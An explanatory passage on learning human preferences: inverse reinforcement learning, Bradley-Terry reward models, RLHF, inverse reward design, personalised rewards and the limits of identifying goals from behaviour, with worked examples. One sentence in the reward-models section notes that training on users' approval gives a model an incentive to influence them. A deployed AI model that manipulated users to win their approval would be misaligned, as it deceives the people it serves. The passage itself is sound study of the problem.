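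Some earlier models applied the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues criticised this with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Choosing junction by junction gives the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas their model gives each route a third. Their answer isn't always better, because their model, like other Boltzmann models, gives too much weight to near-duplicates, such as two routes that differ only by a side street.

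The 2008 method also goes wrong when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it models people as risk-seeking because it treats a lucky outcome almost as something a person can choose. Suppose a shortcut has a reward of 0 if it is clear and −10 if it is blocked, with equal probability, while the main road has a certain reward of −1. The 2008 formula gives the shortcut a weight of 0.5e⁰ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰ = 0.50 and the main road a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37, so it predicts that a person will take the shortcut 58% of the time. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, averages the rewards over the possible outcomes before comparing the actions. The shortcut is then worth −5, and the predicted probability of taking it is 2%.

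### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on what was, to their knowledge, the largest IRL problem attempted by 2008. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, and they described each route using 22 features based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns.

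Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route between them. The table shows the average share of the distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, and how many trips had at least 90% in common.

| Model | Distance shared | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
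| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others, but simply predicting the fastest route achieved most of its accuracy, matching 72% of the distance driven. Its advantage over the junction model was clearer in the probabilities the two models gave to the driver's real route. Assuming natural logarithms, the maximum-entropy model's probability was typically almost three times as high. The study fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, so it measured what taxi drivers in general prefer and didn't test whether the method could learn one person's tastes.

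With the learned weights, Bayes' rule can also give the probability of each destination from the first part of a route. In one example with five possible destinations, a taxi heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of the three in the east. The route fitted both of the other destinations, so their relative probabilities depended mostly on the prior.

IRL has since been applied at a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2024 system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The system improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

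### A distribution over reward functions

The methods so far return a single set of weights, even when there is little evidence. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every reward function under consideration. It starts with a prior and updates it on the observed behaviour using Bayes' rule, with the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood. The calculation is the same as in the coffee and tea example, except that each candidate is now a whole reward function.

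Suppose an assistant knows that the cost of a dollar is 0.5, and thinks it equally likely that the person values an hour at $12, $24 or $60. The person then takes the faster route once in the first pair. The probability of this choice is 0.38 at $12, 0.73 at $24 and nearly 1 at $60, so the probabilities of the three values become 18%, 35% and 47%. The person then takes the slower route once in the second pair. Someone who valued an hour at $60 would do this only about 5% of the time, so the probabilities become 40%, 53% and 7%. After two choices, the assistant has almost ruled out $60 but can't yet tell $12 from $24.

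Checking every candidate reward function is impossible when there are more than a handful, so researchers usually sample them at random, drawing the more probable ones more often. This is slow because each new candidate requires working out how a person with those rewards would plan. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had only demonstrated Bayesian IRL in fairly simple environments, while methods based on maximum entropy had learned from images and controlled simulated robots.

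The Bayesian approach also reveals a hidden assumption in Ng and Russell's tie-breaker. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the tie-breaker finds the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. That may suit a maze with a single prize, but it's a strange assumption to make about a person's life.

### When a learned reward carries over and when it doesn't

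When nothing changes, plain imitation can predict people better than IRL, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A reward function helps when the surroundings change. Suppose the extra cost of route A rises from $4 to $6. With the weights learned earlier, the difference in reward falls to 15 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.5 = 0, so the model predicts that the person will now take A only half the time. An imitator that learned "takes A on 73% of days" would still predict 73%. Abbeel and Ng made a similar point about motorways, where repeating a demonstrator's exact movements would be useless because the other cars are never in the same places. In one of their experiments, on a large grid with rewards in a few unknown regions, their method needed far fewer demonstrations than several forms of imitation to approach the demonstrator's performance.

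But a function can have the form of a reward and still only record behaviour. Suppose route A has a reward of ln 0.73 = −0.31 and route B has a reward of ln 0.27 = −1.31. These rewards reproduce the person's choices perfectly under the Boltzmann formula, but they don't depend on tolls, so they still predict 73% after the price rise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the observed action probabilities is always a reward function that explains the behaviour, even when actions have long-term consequences. This reward function can also be used to compare two policies, as long as the way the world responds and the discount factor stay the same, but its predictions can be wrong if either changes.

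Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which two methods, GAIL and AIRL, learned from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" walking. In both, a neural network learned to tell the demonstrations from the ant's own attempts, while the ant learned to move so that the network couldn't tell them apart. The experimenters then disabled two of the legs. GAIL had learned a signal that depended on how the original body moved, and its ant failed completely. AIRL had separated that signal into a reward and a part that absorbed the effects of the body, and with this reward the ant could learn a new way to crawl. AIRL is guaranteed to recover the right reward only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone, so it may not succeed in other settings.

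Rawat and Rust also cite some evidence from people, in two studies that fitted a model of preferences to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treated group. This is a demanding test, because the model was fitted without any data on how people responded to the treatment. The inferred preferences could still be wrong in some details, since several sets of preferences might have led to the same prediction. Rawat and Rust also warn that a self-driving car could learn rewards that work well in a city but fail in the countryside, if those rewards had incorporated facts about city traffic.

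### Classification, regression and the economists' version

The amount of computation IRL requires has been a persistent problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies as one of the field's main challenges that problems get disproportionately harder to solve as they get larger. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, must recompute a complete plan every time it adjusts the weights.

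*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids this with a method called GenPQR. It first trains an ordinary classifier to predict which action the person takes in each situation, then takes the logarithm of the predicted probabilities. Each logarithm combines an action's immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. To separate the two, the method needs a reference point from the designer, such as the assumption that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. A series of regressions then estimates a long-run total for each action, and subtracting the total for the reference action leaves the immediate reward.

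The route choice has no later steps, so the calculation is short. If route B is the reference, with a reward of zero, the reward of A is ln 0.73 − ln 0.27, or about 1, the same value as in the first equation. Splitting this reward into minutes and dollars still requires a second pair of routes.

Tests on simulated data with known rewards compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method whose second step learns only from moments when the person took the reference action. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. When examples of the reference action were plentiful, the two errors were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.60. These results show that GenPQR makes better use of scarce data, but the simulation fits GenPQR's assumptions.

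Both steps have weaknesses that matter for an assistant in someone's home. If doing nothing bothers the person, every estimated reward will be wrong, although the model will still fit their behaviour perfectly. The logarithms also become unreliable for actions the person rarely takes, so the strongest habits give the least precise estimates of how much a person prefers one thing to another. If someone had coffee on 19 of 20 mornings and tea on the other, the log-odds in favour of coffee are ln 19 ≈ 2.9. With one more morning of tea instead of coffee, they would be 2.2, and with one fewer, they would be infinite.

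Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s. Their dynamic discrete choice models estimate preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust show that the standard version of these models has nearly the same equations as maximum causal entropy IRL and leads to the same choice probabilities. Economists mainly want these models to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark's tax on new cars, for instance, had been high for so long that past sales were little guide to the effects of lowering it. A group of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

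The two fields explain inconsistent choices differently. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them at the time, based partly on things the observer doesn't know. On the 27% of days when the driver takes the slow route, they may have heard about an accident on the toll road. Bayesian IRL treats the same days as mistakes, and maximum-entropy IRL treats them as a preference for some variety. All three explanations can produce the same percentages, so the observer can't tell from the driver's record which is right. The difference matters for an assistant, which should correct a mistake but leave a well-informed detour alone. Asking the driver would often settle it. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare options can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave open, though it takes the person more effort.

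## Learning preferences from choices, edits and reactions

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a whole course of action, such as a drive across a city, but a single choice can also show what someone values. Suppose an assistant offers someone two drafts of each email, one short and one detailed. Each time the person picks a draft, the assistant learns a little about what they like.

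### From choices to values

The standard choice model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a value *r*, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β absorbed into the values. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

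To estimate the values, an algorithm looks for the ones that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising

loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where the sum runs over all the choices. If the person picks the short draft 73 times out of 100, the loss is 69.3 for a gap of 0, 58.3 for a gap of 1 and 66.7 for a gap of 2. It is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.73, which means a gap of ln(73/27) = 0.99, or about 1. A hundred choices still leave a good deal of uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

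The model also predicts comparisons that nobody has made. If a short draft scores 1 higher than a medium one, and the medium one scores 1 higher than a long one, then the short draft should score 2 higher than the long one and be chosen over it 88% of the time. This means the model can't describe someone with circular preferences, such as short over medium, medium over long, and long over short.

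### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request *x* and a response *y* and outputs a value r(*x*, *y*). Unlike a list of values for old drafts, it can score responses that were not in its training data, such as a new email. Developers train it on people's comparisons using the loss above. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alternatively, they can have the language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

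In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to learn rewards from comparisons, and by 2022 developers were using reward models to train ChatGPT and similar systems. The comparisons usually come from annotators. Training on users' own approval instead gives the model an incentive to influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that annotators change their answers when they believe they are shaping a system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. A reward model may therefore learn what annotators think a machine should be taught, which can differ from what they would want for themselves.

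### Total reward or regret

When people compare two clips of a robot at work, it's less obvious what they are judging. Most research assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have certain outcomes,

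regret = V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the total reward still to come from a state if every later decision is the best one.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two clips both start with the robot five steps from the goal. It takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible.

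The two models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a higher total reward than one of someone sensibly keeping their money. If the reward for each step changed from −1 to +1, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, so the total-reward model would predict the same choices. But a robot that received +1 for every step would get the most reward by never reaching the goal.

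Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game and had them compare pairs of short clips from it. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss per choice was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typically giving the person's real choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model fits better, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

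The choice of model made more difference when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the total-reward model. With several hundred, both models always did well. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

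Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer instead of changing the preference model. They showed people each clip's regret or total reward, trained them to judge by one or the other, or reworded the question. The first two methods made choices fit the intended model significantly better, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. When people were trained on one game and then compared clips from another, the training in total reward carried over but the training in regret didn't, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. The researchers note that the regret and total-reward models mostly coincide when a language model is trained on single responses, but are likely to differ for assistants that carry out long tasks.

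### Behaviour as a choice from a set of options

People also reveal preferences when nobody has asked them to compare anything. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the Boltzmann formula can cover many kinds of behaviour. They treat whatever a person does as a choice *c* from a set of options C:

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c′*)))

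The function ψ converts each option into something the reward function can score, usually a course of action by the robot. To interpret a new kind of behaviour, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant.

| Behaviour | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrating a task | Every way the person could have acted | The way they did act |
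| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned movement, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The robot stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Praising or scolding | Praise, or a scolding | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

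Suppose a robot reaches for an old newspaper to throw it away, and the person switches the robot off. Letting the robot carry on has a value of −3 to the person if they want to keep the paper and 1 if they don't. Switching it off has a value of 0 either way. With β = 1, someone who wants the paper presses the switch with probability 0.95, and someone who doesn't want it with probability 0.27. After the robot is switched off, the probability that the person wants the paper therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.78. The robot can use this the next time it tidies up, whereas a robot that treated the switch only as a command would reach for the newspaper again.

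Doing nothing is also a choice. If the person watches the robot and leaves it running, the probability that they want the paper falls to 0.06. A system can interpret a user's decision to accept or dismiss an unrequested suggestion in the same way.

An assistant can combine evidence from different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities under the same reward function, as long as each piece of behaviour is independent of the others given the reward. In small simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning the reward estimate. The kind of feedback a person chooses can be evidence too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm probably thinks a nudge wouldn't have been enough.

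### When the assistant assumes the wrong options

Now suppose the person was in another room when the robot threw the newspaper away. They couldn't have pressed the switch, so their inaction is no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5. A robot that assumes they were watching will lower it to 0.06.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

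Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where a robot had to cross a grid with patches of lava. The simulated person chose a route from one set, while the robot assumed they had chosen from another. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot's best route often stayed the same. For most types, the average loss was between −0.04 and 0.23, where a negative loss means the mismatch helped.

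But the average loss was 2.06 when the two sets partly overlapped and the best route was only in the robot's set. In one such case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through plenty of lava, when they wanted the opposite.

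Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot assume a large set of options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. This won't prevent the peanut mistake, which comes from assuming too many options. They also suggest that the robot could check with the person when a choice looks odd given the options it has assumed.

### Edits to a draft

When someone edits an assistant's draft for their own purposes, they also show that they prefer the new version to the old one, without giving separate feedback. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that learns from such edits. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points". The assistant stores the description with the context. For the next draft, it finds the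 most similar earlier contexts, merges their descriptions and adds the result to its instructions. The user can read and correct the descriptions, which would be difficult if the preferences were stored in a neural network's weights.

The researchers tested this over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 played the user, with preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant wasn't told the type. Learning reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

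Two simpler versions inferred one preference and applied it to every document. For summaries, they increased editing by 20% and 35% compared with not learning at all. One person can want different things in different situations, and a single description that averages those preferences may not fit any of the situations.

The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred the assistant's to the best alternative method's 73% of the time. Three other people edited summaries according to preferences the researchers had given them, and left 60% unchanged. Neither test shows how well the system learns someone's own preferences from their edits. Today's language models would probably write better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

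An unedited draft is harder to interpret than an edited one. Suppose a person would prefer a corrected version, but the effort of making the correction exactly offsets the benefit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they will leave the draft alone half the time. An assistant that ignores the effort will infer that the draft was as good as the corrected version.

### The state of a room

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. You know not to knock it over, even if you have never met its builder, because someone must have put a lot of effort into it.

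*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for inferring a person's preferences from the state of a room when a robot arrives. For each possible reward function, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that a person with those rewards might have taken beforehand and that lead to the room's present state. It then looks for the reward function that makes this state most probable.

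Suppose two equally short paths cross a room and a vase stands on one of them. A person who doesn't care about the vase takes each path half the time, and breaks the vase if they take the one it stands on. A person who does care always takes the other path. If the vase is still intact after one crossing, the probability that the person cares about it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it is still intact after five crossings, the probability is 0.97.

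In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a robot told only to reach a door went around a vase. In another test, it had no orders, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and started picking more. In a third, a battery was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot inferred that the person wanted the train kept running and replaced its battery when it ran down. Robots designed to avoid changing things also went around the vase, but they didn't pick apples, and they didn't replace the battery unless their orders mentioned the train.

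The method failed when the vase was somewhere the person had no reason to walk. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it wasn't told where the person had started, because it then considered routes that would have passed the vase.

The robot's inference also depends on how long it assumes the person has been acting. Two apples picked in a few minutes suggest someone wants apples, but two picked over a whole day suggest they hardly care. The experiments used tiny simulated worlds with known rules and hand-written features, so a real home would be much harder. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should start on a task it has inferred, since it might do that instead of what the person asked for.

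### A stated objective as evidence

A robot can treat even an explicit objective as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, and then the robot encounters lava. If the robot takes its reward function literally, it may drive into the lava, because the function doesn't account for it.

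Inverse reward design assumes that the engineer picked this objective because it led to good behaviour in the tests:

P(stated objective | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the tests)

Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on maps without lava. The stated objective is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass but no evidence about lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose the direct route takes three steps and crosses one square of lava, a detour takes five steps, and each step reduces the total reward by 1. The robot assigns equal probability to lava rewards of −10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so the expected reward is −3 for the direct route and −5 for the detour, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava. If it compares the worst cases instead, −13 and −5, it will take the detour. Hadfield-Menell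 and colleagues combined inverse reward design with this kind of caution.

In the simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated objective literally, even when the cautious robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements from each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made the inference harder.

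The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Asking the designer questions can help. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and selects the questions whose answers would be most informative. It substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

### Pooled and personal preferences

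The calculations so far assume that all the evidence comes from one person, but a standard reward model fits one reward function to comparisons pooled from many people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward function gives both responses about the same score, which suits neither user.

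With a third option, pooling users' choices can produce a clear preference that nobody has. Suppose half of an email assistant's users value a formal draft at 2, a mixed one at 1 and a casual one at −2. The other half value the casual draft at 2, the mixed one at 1 and the formal one at −2. Between formal and mixed, the first group picks formal 73% of the time and the second group 5%, an average of 39%. Casual is also picked over mixed 39% of the time on average. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will therefore score the mixed draft about 0.45 higher than the other two, although it is nobody's favourite. This compromise might be sensible for a notice that everyone has to read, but it is unnecessary for private emails because the assistant can write a different draft for each user.

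If the groups differ in size, the larger group's preference can determine what everyone gets. Suppose 70% of users prefer formal drafts to casual ones by 2, and the rest prefer casual ones by 2. The pooled model scores the formal draft 0.63 higher, so an assistant that always picks the higher-scoring draft will give every user formal drafts.

Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but few people will make thousands of comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a compromise called LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. LoRe learns a small number of reward directions from everyone's choices, and then only needs to learn how much weight each user gives to each direction:

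r_u(*x*, *y*) = w_u1 d₁(*x*, *y*) + w_u2 d₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are a response's scores along the shared directions, and the weights w_u belong to user *u*. Suppose the directions are formality and length. One user has weights of 2 and −1, and another has −2 and −1, so they disagree about formality but both dislike long emails. If one draft is a point more formal and a point longer than another, the gap is 1 for the first user and −3 for the second. The first user would pick the longer, more formal draft 73% of the time, and the second would pick it 5% of the time. Real directions come from the data and may not have such clear meanings.

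Predicting individual choices is still difficult, even with larger models. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports how often fine-tuned reward models predicted which response a particular user preferred, a task where guessing would score 50%. On a test set from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 67% of the time and one with 70 billion was right 71%. On a second test set, PRISM, both were right about 63% of the time.

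*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding a user's past interactions to a reward model's input made it less accurate. The history shows what the user wanted from earlier requests, but the model has to work out what that implies for the new one. The researchers therefore had a separate model turn the history into criteria for the current request, and also fine-tuned reward models for personalisation. These models still fell short of the best possible score on the benchmark.

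## What behaviour cannot settle about a person's goals

More data about the people they help would improve most assistants, but even a complete record of what a person does in every situation would leave some questions about their goals unanswered. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour alone.

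### Different rewards, same behaviour

A simple recipe changes a reward function without changing any of the choices it leads to. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state and define a new reward

R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ E[Φ(*s′*)]

where *s′* is the next state. Researchers call this potential shaping. Over a sequence of steps, the additions are Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁), then γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person starts. Every course of action therefore gains the same amount, and the best one is still the best.

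Suppose someone who works from home is always either at their desk or in the kitchen. At each step they can stay or move to the other place, and γ is 0.9. They enjoy the kitchen, so staying there has a reward of 1, but walking to it has a reward of −1. Φ is 0 for the desk and −20 for the kitchen. The table shows the reward for each choice before and after shaping, and the total if the person chooses well from then on.

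| Choice | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk, stay | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| At the desk, go to the kitchen | −1 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| In the kitchen, stay | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| In the kitchen, go back | 0 | −20 | 7.2 | −12.8 |

The shaped reward describes someone who loves walking into the kitchen, mildly dislikes being there and dreads leaving. Yet under both rewards, going to the kitchen is worth 0.8 more than staying at the desk, and staying in the kitchen is worth 2.8 more than leaving. With β = 1, a person with either reward would go to the kitchen 69% of the time and, once there, stay 94% of the time.

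In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how large this ambiguity is for people who follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. An observer can choose any long-run value for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. The example has four unknown rewards but only two independent probabilities from behaviour, so two numbers remain free.

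While the home stays the same, this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping never changes how a reward function ranks policies. The only other changes that preserve this ranking are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average reward the same. An assistant could use either reward in the table and give the same advice.

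However, helping often changes what a person's actions lead to. Suppose the assistant starts mopping the kitchen, so that anyone who walks in is back at the desk one step later. For someone with the original reward, a visit is now worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so they stay at the desk. For someone with the shaped reward, it is worth 17 − 0.9 = 16.1, so they keep walking in.

The same difference lets an observer tell the two apart. Cao and colleagues proved that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. The home with mopping and the home without it differ enough. But the person must have the same reward function in both, and the observer must have the right choice model. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

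### Wanting sweets, or wanting health and failing

Even observing someone in every possible environment won't separate what they want from how good they are at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" to mean everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes. It proves that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because the person might have a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function.

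Consider someone who keeps eating sweets. Each of these explanations, with the details filled in, can predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Sweets | They pick what they want most |
| To avoid sweets | They pick what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | They eat sweets regardless |
| Health | They give in when sweets are within reach |

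An assistant that accepts the first explanation will buy more sweets, and one that accepts the last may offer to keep them out of the house. Further observation can't help it choose, because under Bayes' rule each new observation multiplies the probabilities of all four explanations by the same number. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use whichever theory is more convenient, but the right way for an assistant to help depends on which explanation is true.

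Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour itself. "They eat sweets regardless" adds almost nothing to that program, so it is one of the simplest explanations. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and does whatever achieves it least, and the program for this counterpart needs only two extra minus signs.

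The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A good account of a shopper would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. But the mirror-image explanation is enough to show that simplicity is not a reliable guide to a person's goals, because it reverses what would count as help.

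### How much do modest assumptions help?

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation. An assistant could be given some of these too, and it might not need many.

One candidate assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. In the Boltzmann model, this means β is positive. If someone chooses sweets over fruit 88% of the time, β = 1 implies that sweets are worth 2 more to them than fruit, and β = −1 implies that sweets are worth 2 less. Requiring a positive β rules out the second interpretation, even for a person who wants to be healthy but gives in on most evenings.

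A weaker assumption would only limit how badly someone chooses. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a stated limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best. They keep only the reward functions under which everyone they observe stays within their limit. They prove that this can recover the right set of reward functions even when nobody observed is close to optimal, provided the behaviour is varied enough and no limit is so strict that it excludes the true reward function. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount.

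The same calculation works for one person in two situations. Let the values of sweets and fruit add up to 1, and suppose the true values are 0.2 for sweets and 0.8 for fruit. On evenings at home the person takes sweets 90% of the time, so they get 0.26 on average, which is 0.54 less than the best possible. Setting the limit on this shortfall at 0.54 keeps the true values in the set, but it allows sweets to be worth anything from 0.2 to 1. Suppose the person also buys fruit 90% of the time when shopping after a meal, and the limit for these choices is 0.09. The value of sweets can then be at most 0.55, which rules out a strong preference for them.

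Modest assumptions can support substantial conclusions, but the conclusion here depends mostly on the two limits. Somebody had to decide that this person's shopping is a better guide to their goals than their snacking. That seems reasonable, but the records of their behaviour can't establish it.

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she was estimating the odds or studying Bob. To do the same with a human brain, we would first have to know what its activity represents.

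### Errors in the choice model

In practice, an assistant's choice model is at least slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a small error can do. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. A wrong but positive β does no harm by this measure, because it only changes the size of the rewards. But any error in the discount factor, however small, can result in a distance of at least 0.5. So can any error about what actions lead to, such as a mistake about what a guest believes is in the tea tin.

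This can happen in the desk and kitchen example. If Φ is −1,000 for the kitchen instead of −20, the shaped reward is 899 for walking in, −99 for staying and −1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is still to go to the kitchen and stay there, so an algorithm that assumes 0.9 could arrive at this reward function. Suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.91, and the assistant plans with that number. Staying in the kitchen forever is worth −99/0.09 = −1,100, which is worse than the −1,000 for leaving. Walking in and straight out is worth 899 − 910 = −11. The best plan is now to stay out of the kitchen, the opposite of what the person wants.

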